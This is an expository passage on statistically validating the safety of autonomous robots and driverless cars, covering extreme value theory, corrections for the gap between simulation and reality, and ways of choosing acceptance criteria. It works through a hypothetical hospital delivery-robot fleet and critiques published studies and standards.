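Extreme value theory can estimate how often failures happen from data that contains none. It fits a curve to near misses, recorded in a simulator or in real operation, and extends the curve to the point of contact. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits a 2006 study by Songchitruksa and Tarko with using the method to link near misses at city junctions to crashes without crash records.

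A usual measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. Analysts keep the events in which it falls below a threshold *u* and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The chance that such a near miss becomes a contact is then:

**(1 + ξ × u ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Here σ (sigma) describes how widely the near misses spread below the threshold, and ξ (xi) describes the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at some point, and events beyond it have zero probability.

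Suppose one hospital delivery in 1,000 has a time to collision below 1 second, and the fit gives σ = 0.2 and ξ = −0.1. The chance of contact is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000 near misses, which means about one contact per million deliveries. If half of the contacts injure someone, the injury rate is again 0.5 per million. But the answer depends heavily on ξ:

| Fitted ξ | Contacts per million deliveries |
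|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3.2 |
| −0.10 | 1.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

The fleet would need 100 days to record 1,000 near misses, and with that many, the typical error in ξ is still about 0.03.

The threshold also matters, because a loose one lets ordinary encounters distort the fit and a strict one leaves few events. Analysts usually choose it by looking at plots. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, warns that such subjective choices can bias the result and proposes estimating the threshold along with the rest of the model.

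The theory also assumes that the events are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the curve continues smoothly from near misses to crashes. He and colleagues suggest extreme value theory as one way to bound residual risk, but caution that most practical cases may not satisfy its assumptions. The hospital has clear reason to doubt that they hold, because in most of its near misses the robot detects the person and brakes late, whereas in a collision caused by a knocked camera it doesn't detect the person at all. Even a thousand cases of late braking would therefore provide little evidence of how often such collisions happen.

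### The record against real crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such predictions with police records for five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, once with drivers that followed fixed rules and once with drivers that a machine-learning model had learned from real traffic. The table gives the number of junctions where the predicted yearly crash count fell within the 95% interval around the recorded one:

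| Method | Junctions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Near misses of learned drivers, each hour fitted separately | 5 of 5 |
| Near misses of learned drivers, all hours fitted together | 3 of 5 |
| Near misses of rule-based drivers | 0 of 5 |
| Crashes of learned drivers, counted directly | 0 of 5 |

The study deliberately did not adjust the rule-based drivers to the junctions, and their predictions were either zero or statistically invalid. Direct counting gave no crashes at three junctions, 1,752 a year at the fourth and 47,304 a year at the fifth, while the real figures were between 0.3 and 2.7 a year. The learned drivers' training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so their near misses were more realistic than their crashes.

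Getting all five junctions right is weaker evidence than it seems, because each had only one to eight crashes in three years, which makes the intervals wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been right for all five.

The published formula for the yearly total also seems to leave out the number of near misses in each observation period. The fitted curve gives the chance of a crash per near miss, but the formula multiplies this only by the number of periods in a year. Including the number of near misses would raise the predictions wherever a period contains more than one.

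Other applications have had no crashes to check their estimates against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's driverless cars and could compare its estimates only with severe near misses. At most sites, the estimates were higher than the number of severe near misses observed. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a later extension that estimates crash risk along whole road corridors and includes near misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure.

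### Failures that the simulator does not contain

Like automated searches, these methods can't find a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator. If the true rate is 2.5 injuries per million deliveries, two of them caused by glass doors, and the simulated hospital has no glass doors, then importance sampling, splitting and extreme value theory would all give 0.5 injuries per million. More runs would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

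Simulators often leave out parts of the real world to save work. The 2023 study of dense reinforcement learning varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather. The Autoware tests gave the driving system the true position of every road user, so they could not reveal a crash caused by failing to recognise a pedestrian. If the hospital's simulator did the same with patients, it would miss every injury caused by a knocked camera, which accounted for 50 of the 51 injuries per million deliveries before the repair.

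## Correcting simulated failure rates for the real world

The simulation gap is the difference between the real failure rate and the simulated one. In the example with the missing glass doors, it is 2.0 injuries per million deliveries. The hospital can either require a simulated rate far enough below the target to allow for the gap, or measure the gap with real robots.

### Four terms under one limit

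He and colleagues turn the first option into a theorem. The real failure rate is below a limit θ if:

**simulated rate + sampling error + machine error + surroundings error < θ**

For the hospital, the terms might be:

| Term | Example of what causes it | Injuries per million deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rate | | 0.5 |
| Sampling error | The number of simulated runs is finite | 0.1 |
| Machine error | The real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones | 0.3 |
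| Surroundings error | Real children run out of doorways more often | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1.2 |

The simulated rate is half the target of 1.0, but the total is above it, so the hospital hasn't shown that its fleet is safe enough. More simulated runs could remove only the sampling error, which would lower the total to 1.1, still above the target.

In their proof, He and colleagues start with the real robot in the real hospital and change one thing at a time. They replace the real hospital with the simulated one, then the real robot with the simulated one, and finally the exact simulated failure rate with the rate measured in a limited number of runs. Each replacement may raise or lower the rate, and the theorem adds up the sizes of the changes.

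Adding the sizes of the errors is cautious because errors in opposite directions cancel. If weak brakes add 0.3 injuries but calmer corridors than those in the simulation remove 0.3, the real rate is still about 0.5. With the figures in the table, the real rate could be from zero to 1.2. A fleet that misses the condition may therefore still meet the target.

The exact sampling error is unknown, so any limit on it also needs a confidence level. To be 95% sure that the simulated rate is no more than 0.1 too low, the hospital would need about 135 million plain simulation runs, or fewer with importance sampling.

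### Measuring the modelling errors

The machine and surroundings errors measure how far the simulation is from the real distribution of scenarios, which nobody knows. The theorem shows how to combine these errors but doesn't give their values.

If the simulated rate is exactly 0.5 and the modelling errors add up to at most 0.6, the real rate is at most 1.1. Establishing that 1.1 limit from real trials alone would take 2.7 million deliveries without an injury. The theorem therefore reduces real testing only if engineers can show that the modelling errors are that small with fewer real deliveries.

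One way is to build the proof's intermediate step, a real robot in a simulated hospital. The robot could drive through an empty hall while software adds simulated patients to its sensor data, much like the test-track experiment that surrounded a real car with virtual traffic. Nobody can get hurt, so engineers can concentrate on dangerous scenarios. This setup tests the real motors and brakes, but not how well the real camera picks out a patient.

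To correct for differences between the real and simulated surroundings, He and colleagues suggest estimating density ratios, which are how many times as common each scenario is in reality as in the simulation. If no dangerous scenario is more than *r* times as common, the real rate is at most *r* times the rate for the real robot in the simulated hospital. In the example, this second rate could be as high as 0.9. At that rate, a surroundings error of 0.3 corresponds to an *r* of 1.33, and the hospital would need an *r* of 1.11 or less to reach its target.

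The hospital can measure some of these ratios long before anyone is injured. For example, corridor cameras could count how often children run out of doorways, which happens far more often than injuries do. But the method only works if the simulator produces every dangerous scenario at least occasionally. If it never produces a collision with a glass door, the ratio for that collision is infinite. He and colleagues also concede that the gap is hard to calculate because real distributions of scenarios are irregular and have many dimensions.

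### What removing the verified region achieves

In a second theorem, He and colleagues argue that the total error shrinks if engineers first set aside a verified region. Suppose again that nine in ten deliveries fall inside that region. Each run from the remaining tenth then replaces ten ordinary runs.

Only the sampling error changes, because deliveries inside the region cause no injuries in simulation or in the real world, so they added nothing to the modelling errors. The proof rewrites the sampling error as the error from ten times as many ordinary runs. The next step is an assertion that this error is strictly smaller than before.

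That is true on average, but not for every sample. Suppose the exact simulated rate is 0.5 injuries per million:

- Two million ordinary runs produce one injury on average, and the typical error is 0.5 per million.
- Two million runs from outside the region produce ten injuries on average, and the typical error is 0.16 per million.

If the ordinary runs produce one injury, their estimate is exactly right, while twelve injuries in the other runs would give an estimate of 0.6. The ordinary sample would be closer to the truth in about a third of such comparisons. The theorem applies to the variance of the estimate, which the hospital needs to plan a test.

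Runs from outside the region also need a weight. Ten injuries in 2 million such runs is a rate of 5 per million, but these runs represent only a tenth of all deliveries, so they contribute 0.5 per million to the overall rate. The proof of the second theorem includes this weight, but the first theorem as printed omits it. A hospital that followed the printed version would enter 5 as its simulated rate and 4.5 as its sampling error. The condition would still be safe, but it would reject a fleet whose real rate is half the target.

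The weight can be wrong, because He and colleagues assume that the share of deliveries outside the region is about the same in reality as in simulation. If the real share were one in five instead of one in ten, the same simulated results would mean 1.0 injuries per million. The hospital can check this share against its records of wet floors and blocked sensors.

### Correcting an estimate with paired runs

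Instead of allowing for the gap, the hospital can measure it by repeating real deliveries in the simulator. Injuries are too rare for a small example, so suppose the hospital counts deliveries in which the robot stops too close to a person. It makes 100 real deliveries and simulates each one with the same route, people and obstacles:

| | Too close in simulation | Not too close in simulation |
|---|---|---|
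| Too close in reality | 7 | 5 |
| Not too close in reality | 1 | 87 |

The real rate is 12% and the simulated rate for the same deliveries is 8%. The hospital then simulates another 10,000 deliveries, and the robot stops too close in 10% of them. This formula combines the results:

**Corrected rate = real rate in the pairs + β × (rate in the extra simulations − simulated rate in the pairs)**

The simulated robot stopped too close in 8% of the 100 deliveries and in 10% of the larger set, which shows that the 100 deliveries were slightly easier than average. The real figure of 12% is therefore probably a little low, and the factor β (beta) determines how far to adjust it.

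The basic form of prediction-powered inference sets β to 1, which gives 14%. In effect, the hospital adds 4 percentage points to the 10% from the larger set, because the simulated failure rate was 4 points too low on the pairs.

The method of control variates calculates β from the data. Here β is close to the slope of the line that best predicts the real result from the simulated one. The real robot stopped too close in 7 of the 8 deliveries where the simulated robot did, and in 5 of the other 92. The slope is the difference between these two shares, 0.82. Reducing it slightly to account for the limited number of extra simulations gives a β of 0.81 and a corrected rate of 13.6%.

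The benefit depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between the real and simulated results. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations, and the best choice of β:

**Variance = variance from the real runs alone × (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n))**

The correlation in the example is 0.69, so the 100 pairs are about as informative as 187 real deliveries without a simulator. With unlimited extra simulations, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of real runs needed by 81%, a correlation of 0.5 by 25%, and a correlation of 0.1 by 1%.

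### Savings in real trials

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to a real driverless car and a real four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used prediction-powered inference for a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. It tested a diffusion policy trained on one object and a more general model called π0, with 60 pairs of real and simulated trials in each experiment.

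| Test | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car: closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 138 pairs matched 807 real runs |
| Arm: diffusion policy | 0.72 | More than 25% of real trials saved |
| Arm: π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% saved |
| Four-legged robot: error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost no saving |
| Arm: π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | No saving |

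The car's result is unusually good, probably because the simulator rebuilt each recorded drive with the other vehicles where they had been. A simulator that generates its own traffic would be unlikely to match individual drives so closely.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to improve the correlation by training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. Training on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance fell by only 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate. About 6% more real runs would have had the same effect. Luo and colleagues report a 38% reduction in variance, but they seem not to have accounted for the loss of the training pairs.

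Extra simulations also eventually stop helping. For the diffusion policy, 700 of them narrowed the confidence interval for the arm's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. The differences between real and simulated results in the 60 pairs limited how narrow the interval could get, however many simulations were added. If these differences vary more than the real results do, as happened with the easier positions, prediction-powered inference is worse than ignoring the simulator.

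Badithela and colleagues criticise the confidence intervals that Luo and colleagues use, because these rely on a variance estimated from the same small sample and are too narrow if that estimate is too low. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, such intervals contained the true value less often as the number of extra simulations grew. The intervals from prediction-powered inference are valid for any sample size if the real and simulated cases come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues' own experiment met this condition only roughly, since the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection that they filtered to resemble the real ones.

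### When the real runs contain no failures

These experiments measured distances, tracking errors and partial success at a task, which vary from run to run. None measured injuries. Both methods would have trouble with a hospital trial of 10,000 paired deliveries, because it would most likely contain no injuries.

With control variates, β depends on how the real and simulated results vary together. If every real result is zero, they don't vary together, so β is zero and the simulated results don't affect the estimate. The estimated injury rate and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the confidence interval contains only zero, as if the robots couldn't injure anyone. For the same trial, the ordinary zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 300 injuries per million deliveries.

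With prediction-powered inference, the measured difference between reality and simulation is also zero if no injury occurs in either half of any pair. The corrected rate is then the simulated rate of 0.5 per million, which the real runs have hardly tested. The share of deliveries that injure someone in reality but not in simulation could still be as high as 300 per million. To lower that upper limit to 0.5 per million, so that the total stays within the target, the hospital would need 6 million pairs without an injury, which is twice as many real deliveries as the ordinary test requires.

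The hospital can learn more from its pairs by staging dangerous scenarios. Suppose all the simulated injuries occur when someone steps out close to the robot, which happens in one delivery out of 100,000. In the simulator, 5% of these encounters injure the person, so the simulated rate is 0.5 injuries per million deliveries. The engineers stage 200 such encounters with real robots and dummies, and 15 of them (7.5%) end in a contact hard enough to injure. Replacing the simulated 5% with 7.5% gives a corrected rate of 0.75 per million.

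Even this larger test does not show that the injury rate meets the target. With 15 injuries in 200 encounters, the 95% upper bound is about 11% of encounters, or 1.1 injuries per million deliveries. The correction also takes the encounter frequency from the simulator and covers only the kind of accident the engineers staged.

Both correction methods assume that the real runs are a random sample of ordinary use, so staged runs need to be weighted, as in importance sampling. Luo and colleagues note that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations, but leave adding importance sampling to future work.

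### Limits on the error in a robot's motion

Engineers can compare predicted and actual motion after every command, so they have far more data on movement than on injuries. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, use such comparisons to set a limit on the prediction error for each combination of robot position and command. They call this limit a simulation-gap function and compute it as follows:

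1. They choose a grid of positions and headings, so that every possible state of the robot is close to a grid point.
2. From each grid point, they run every command once through a simple equation of motion and 1,000 times through a detailed simulator with random noise.
3. They fit a function that lies above all the differences between the equation's prediction and the simulator's average.
4. They add margins for the noise and for states between the grid points.

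They then design a controller that avoids obstacles as long as the error stays within the limit. In a test with a simulated TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot), an earlier controller that ignored the noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one never collided. By the zero-failure formula, the new controller's collision rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 per million runs.

The method's 95.95% guarantee covers only the robot's average path. If noise pushes half the runs into the left side of a doorway and half into the right, the average path still goes through the middle. The proof also derives its confidence for one state and command at a time, whereas a robot passes through many states along its path. The limit is also loose, allowing a position error about 11 times the distance the robot can travel in the same hundredth of a second.

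Despite the paper's title, Sangeerth and colleagues measure the gap between an equation and a simulator, and leave measurements on real robots to future work. For the hospital, such a function could help limit the machine error in Theorem 1 by comparing simulated and real braking, but it couldn't measure how often the model fails to recognise a patient.

### Learned world models as simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next, often by generating the video that a robot's camera would record after each command. Engineers can start one from a photograph or a written description, while a conventional simulator needs a three-dimensional model of the building and the physical properties of every object. He et al. suggest using world models to simulate a system's surroundings.

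A world model's video has to end the way the real run would have ended, a property that Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation. Whether the robot succeeds is a separate question from whether the video is faithful. In the video, the robot may stop safely in front of a patient because its own model works well, or because the world model made the floor less slippery than it really is.

Wan and colleagues describe two recent systems that rely on human judgement. VeoEval runs robot models inside Veo, Google's video generator, under normal, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult conditions, and a person decides whether each run succeeded. For GigaWorld-1, people rate each video on a four-level scale that combines task success with the video's fidelity, and a vision-language model learns to reproduce their ratings on a much larger collection. The hospital can't tell from a single combined score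 whether a low rating reflects a bad robot or a bad video. People also can't easily see subtle errors, such as a brake that works slightly too well, although they can spot a trolley that vanishes.

Paired runs can correct a world model just as they can any other simulator, because the correction doesn't assume accurate predictions. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring how well world-model results correlate with real ones as the models improve. For rare injuries, the lack of failures in the real runs is still a problem, and the world model's training data may lack them too, as the learned drivers' data did in the Leeds study.

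### How driving researchers measure the gap

Research on driverless cars has rarely measured how the gap between simulation and reality affects safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce it. The most common measurements, in 107 studies, compared sensor data or perception, for example how closely a simulated image resembles a real one. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

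A better image doesn't necessarily make a test more accurate, because the car may brake at the same moment either way. But a small timing error can decide the result if the car brakes at the last possible moment. Tracing such effects requires measurements at several stages. Only 61 studies combined at least two of four kinds of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), and only three used all four. Even those three may not have traced how an error at one stage affects the next. In addition, 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material that would let someone else check their results.

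Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend collecting paired runs and reporting every combination of passing and failing, as in the hospital's table of 100 deliveries. In five deliveries, only the real robot stopped too close. These are cases of false confidence, because the simulator missed a real problem. In one delivery, only the simulated robot stopped too close, which is a false alarm. The overall failure rates, 12% for the real robot and 8% in simulation, differ by four deliveries, but the simulator was wrong about six. If there had been five false alarms instead of one, the two rates would have been equal even though the simulator was wrong about ten deliveries.

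Using a second simulator is a weaker check. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality. For example, if a hospital floor plan doesn't show the glass doors, two simulators built from it would both leave them out.

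## Deciding whether to deploy

After allowing for errors in its simulation, the hospital can show only that its repaired fleet injures at most 1.2 people per million deliveries. Its acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk below which it considers deployment acceptable, is 1.0. Another equally defensible method of choosing that criterion could have given a figure that the fleet meets.

### Five ways to choose an acceptance criterion

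Betschinske and colleagues list four rationales that ISO 21448 offers for choosing a criterion, and a fifth from later research.

The first principle, which gives no fixed number, is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose softer bumpers for the whole fleet cost $40,000 and would prevent one injury every two years. The hospital would have to fit them unless the cost was far out of proportion to the benefit, even if the fleet already met its target.

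Another approach requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. If porters pushing trolleys injure two people per million deliveries, the limit for the robots is also two per million. The hospital would need a record of the porters' accidents to set this limit, and people may not report minor injuries such as a bruised ankle.

Minimal endogenous mortality, a principle used in the railway standard EN 50126, compares the risk a technical system adds with natural mortality. The standard starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about two in 10,000 a year among older children, and lets the system add at most a twentieth of that. It also allows one slight injury per 1,000 people a year. With 4,000 people in the hospital at any time, that would allow four slight injuries a year, or 1.1 per million deliveries.

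A positive risk balance means that the system causes less harm than it prevents. If the robots prevent five injuries a year that porters would get from pushing heavy trolleys, they must cause fewer than five a year, or fewer than 1.4 per million deliveries.

The fifth rationale, "effectively no fleet incidents", is the strictest. If it means less than one expected injury over the fleet's lifetime, and the robots last ten years, the limit is about 0.03 per million.

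With an upper estimate of 1.2, the fleet meets two of these four numerical limits and misses the other two. A hospital has to choose its rationale before seeing the estimate, because afterward it could pick one that justifies either deploying the fleet or rejecting it.

### From a criterion to a test: emergency braking

A validation target is the test result that engineers accept as evidence that the system meets the criterion. ISO 21448 illustrates the step from one to the other with automatic emergency braking. Such a system sometimes brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the car behind may then hit it. In the example, the system may brake falsely no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions:

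**Distance between rear-end collisions = distance all vehicles drive in a year ÷ rear-end collisions in that year**

Suppose a country's vehicles drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions. That is one collision every 3 million kilometres, so the criterion is at most one false braking in that distance. The zero-failure formula for real trials then gives the validation target:

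**Test distance with no false braking = −ln(1 − confidence) × 3 million km**

| Confidence | Multiplier | Test distance |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 | 3.3 million km |
| 95% | 3.0 | 9.0 million km |
| 99% | 4.6 | 13.8 million km |

The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, which means a system exactly at the limit would pass one test in three. They write that raising the confidence level to 99% requires 4.6 times the distance, but their formula gives 4.2. A factor of 4.6 would be right if the starting level were 63%.

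Engineers can add a safety factor, which the standard requires to be at least 1. A factor of 2 would double each distance in the table. Engineers can also make the criterion stricter by using the highest plausible figure for distance driven and the lowest for collisions.

The comparison is too strict because most false brakings don't lead to a collision, but it is also too lenient because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. A system that brakes falsely as often as people collide might therefore cause more collisions than it prevents.

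### Testing for something more common than harm

The standard offers a correction for the first problem. It converts the limit on collisions into a limit on false braking:

**Allowed rate of false braking = allowed rate of harmful collisions ÷ (chance that a car is close behind × chance that its driver can't avoid the collision × chance that the collision is severe enough to count)**

Suppose a car is close behind in one out of ten false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one out of ten of those cases, and every collision counts towards the limit. One false braking in 100 then causes a collision, so a limit of one collision per 3 million kilometres allows one false braking per 30,000 kilometres. The test distance needed for 95% confidence falls from 9 million kilometres to 90,000.

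Putze and colleagues find three faults in this calculation. Each probability should depend on all the earlier steps in the chain, but the standard's formula uses only the previous one. Several kinds of dangerous behaviour can cause the same harm, so they have to share one allowance. The probabilities also depend on the system, because a car that selects motorway routes more often will have traffic close behind it more often. If one false braking in 20 led to a collision instead of one in 100, the test would need to be five times as long.

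The hospital could use the same method by counting contacts. If half of all contacts injure someone, its limit of one injury per million deliveries corresponds to two contacts per million. Showing that the fleet meets this limit would take 1.5 million contact-free deliveries, which the full fleet could complete in 150 days instead of 300. The shorter test depends on the assumption that half of contacts cause injury. If the robots hit people harder than the engineers assumed, that fraction could be higher, and the test could pass an unsafe fleet.

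### Ten ways to reduce road testing

Converting the criterion in this way is one of ten approaches to reducing road tests that Betschinske and colleagues assessed:

| Approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Count a dangerous behaviour instead of the harm | The link between the two may depend on the system |
| Measure a trigger and the system's response to it separately | Figures from older systems may not fit the new one |
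| Test redundant channels separately | Channels may share a cause of failure |
| Accept lower confidence | More unsafe systems pass |
| Use a sequential test | The main benefit comes only when failures occur |
| Use Bayesian statistics | No standard method turns expert knowledge into a prior |
| Drive on riskier routes | Nobody has shown how to correct the results |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Results depend on the choice of near-miss measure |
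| Replay recorded drives | Recordings may not fit new sensors |
| Test selected scenarios | Nobody has settled how much coverage is enough |

The hospital could use the second approach by adding to its staged encounters with dummies a measurement of how often real people step out close to a robot. If the upper bounds on the two figures each have 97.5% confidence, their product is an upper bound on the injury rate with at least 95% confidence. This saves time only if encounters are much more common than injuries, and the staged encounters have to resemble those in the corridors.

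Bayesian statistics can shorten a test without adding evidence. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice meant to represent no prior knowledge, gives extra weight to failure rates near zero. With this prior, the hospital would need 1.9 million clean deliveries instead of 3.0 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior, which requires the full 3.0 million, until researchers agree on how to include outside knowledge.

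Replaying recorded drives already saves work when only the software changes, because engineers can feed old sensor data to the new version. But old recordings don't match what a new or repositioned camera would have captured. The only evidence found of a method to convert old recordings for new sensors was a company's 2021 press release.

They conclude that there is no broadly accepted and fully specified method for any of the ten. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. But Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, funded the research and would benefit from shorter tests, so the negative conclusion is unlikely to reflect its interests.

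### Three thresholds and their units

He and colleagues cite three numerical thresholds as examples of levels at which society could accept large-scale deployment, each in a different unit:

| Threshold | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | Per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | Failures that prevent a safe flight and landing |
| 1 in 10,000 | Per item a robot handles | Probably failed or damaged items |
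| 5 in 10 million | Per person in the population, presumably per year | Deaths |

The source cited for the aviation figure is a European specification for small aeroplanes. *System Design and Analysis*, an older text for large aeroplanes by Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, explains how regulators chose the figure. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together.

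Nobody could check that limit until engineers had analysed every system on the aeroplane. The authorities therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failure conditions that could prevent a safe landing. They divided the limit equally among these conditions, giving each one in a billion. The limit for the whole aeroplane is 100 times the one-in-a-billion figure that He and colleagues cite.

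The limit also varies with the type of aircraft. US guidance for small aeroplanes applies the limit of one in a billion only to the commuter category, and one in 100 million to other aeroplanes of about 6,000 pounds or more. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to use one in a billion for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

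These figures don't cover software errors. The JAA considered it infeasible to determine how many errors remain after testing, or of what kind, so software had to meet requirements for how engineers develop and check it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance for large aeroplanes, also exempts evacuation equipment such as emergency lighting from the probability rule. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability, so the FAA accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead. Both problems apply to a robot among people, because its model is software and it meets situations too varied to list. The aviation figures are therefore a weak precedent for a numerical limit on AI failures.

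He and colleagues take the figure of one in 10,000 items from Howe and Liu's 2025 article in *Science Robotics* on the real-world reliability of robotic manipulation. As a limit on injuries, it would allow a robot that handles 10,000 items a day to hurt somebody every day. It makes sense only as a limit on failures such as dropped items, which are mostly task failures.

The driverless-car figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people. A news summary, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), reports that they were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China. Half judged risks from human-driven cars and half judged risks from driverless ones. Half of the driverless-car group accepted a death rate of 5 in 10 million people, which is 350 times lower than the current global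 rate of 17.4 per 100,000.

He and colleagues call this a crash rate, but the survey asked about deaths. The figure of 17.4 matches an annual World Health Organization estimate, so the threshold is presumably also annual. In a country of 100 million people, that threshold would allow 50 deaths a year.

A limit per head of population doesn't account for exposure. A company with only 100 driverless cars in that country could kill 49 people a year and still meet it. A regulator needs a rate per mile or per trip to decide whether a small fleet is safe enough to expand.

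The same survey also produced a much looser criterion. Liu and colleagues call the risk tolerable if driverless cars are four to five times as safe as human drivers, which would allow about 3.5 to 4.4 deaths per 100,000 people. That is 70 to 90 times the figure He and colleagues chose. The survey results can inform the choice between the two criteria but aren't enough to settle it.

### How Waymo approves a release

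Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses twelve criteria to decide whether to release a new version of its system. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe them:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit a weakness, and with what harm |
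| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car responds when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
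| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Unresolved risks above "very low", with deadlines |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service |

Some of these criteria compare the car directly with people. For collision avoidance, Waymo can compare the car with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. For predicted collision risk, it combines actual collisions with simulations of how near-collisions might have ended, and compares the resulting rate with that of human drivers. Other criteria measure whether staff have finished a process, such as analysing every hazard on a list.

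The high severity assessment also includes how often testing reveals new kinds of dangerous scenario. This is the same sort of evidence as the hospital's count of intervention types that occurred only once.

Each method has an owner who writes a report on the new version and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which has approved the targets beforehand, then decides whether to deploy. A separate team documents and challenges the whole process in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

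The Safety Board weighs the twelve results by judgement instead of adding them into a total, because a fully numerical sum of such different risks is "not currently achievable", as Favarò and colleagues write. No criterion automatically overrides the rest, and one failed indicator seldom decides the outcome. But single events have blocked a planned release or restricted a current one.

Judgement lets Waymo act on a serious problem that would barely change an average, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. The paper gives no targets, so a reader can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. Waymo also sets the targets, measures the results and makes the decision. Favarò and colleagues want the industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure, then on minimum benchmarks. The crash record after release, covered in the next section, provides a more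 independent check.

Approval can come with conditions. Waymo may exclude dense fog, introduce the new version in stages, cap the fleet's total mileage or divide that mileage among cities according to how well it understands each one. Favarò and colleagues describe the mileage cap as a way to control residual risk. The cap lowers the expected number of injuries but not the risk per mile.

### When a good average hides a dangerous ward

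Suppose the hospital's fleet injures 0.5 people per million deliveries, half of what the target allows, and every injury happens in the rehabilitation ward. Patients there are learning to walk again, and a light push can topple them. If 1% of deliveries pass through the ward, the rate there is 50 injuries per million deliveries. The fleet would meet its target while injuring nearly two patients a year.

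ISO 21448 has a rule against this. As Putze and colleagues quote it, the standard requires the residual risk to be below the criterion and also requires "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk" for specific road users. It gives no number for "unreasonable", so an assessor still has to decide whether 50 per million is too much for a rehabilitation ward.

Risk in the rehabilitation ward should be judged separately from the average, because the hospital can predict that those patients will fall more easily. Defenders of averages can reply that risk is never spread evenly, and that after any injury somebody could define a group narrow enough to have an alarming rate, such as people who walk past the third-floor lift at noon. This is a good reason to choose the groups before looking at the injuries, or to require a known cause for the higher rate.

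A second reply is to give each group its own limit, but it is difficult to gather enough evidence that a single group's limit is met. The ward receives 36,500 deliveries a year, so showing that its injury rate is below one per million deliveries would take 82 years without an injury. Showing that it is below ten per million would still take eight years. The hospital would have to rely on staged pushes with dummies or keep the robots out of the ward.

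Favarò and colleagues argue that a company must judge both averages and individual events, rather than choose between them. They also say this resolves the apparent conflict between reducing total harm and following principles about how to treat people, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the ethical questions remain complex. Their claim goes too far. If a software update would prevent three injuries a year among staff but cause one among rehabilitation patients, measuring both effects wouldn't tell the hospital whether to install it.

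The objection rules out using an average as the only criterion. The average can still be one of two conditions, the other being that the hospital must fix or exclude any known scenario with an unusually high risk. A positive risk balance needs this second condition most, because the robots spare one group, the porters, and hit another, the patients.

### What robot standards require

The hospital can't take its criterion from the main safety rules for robots, because none of them limits how often an AI model may fail.

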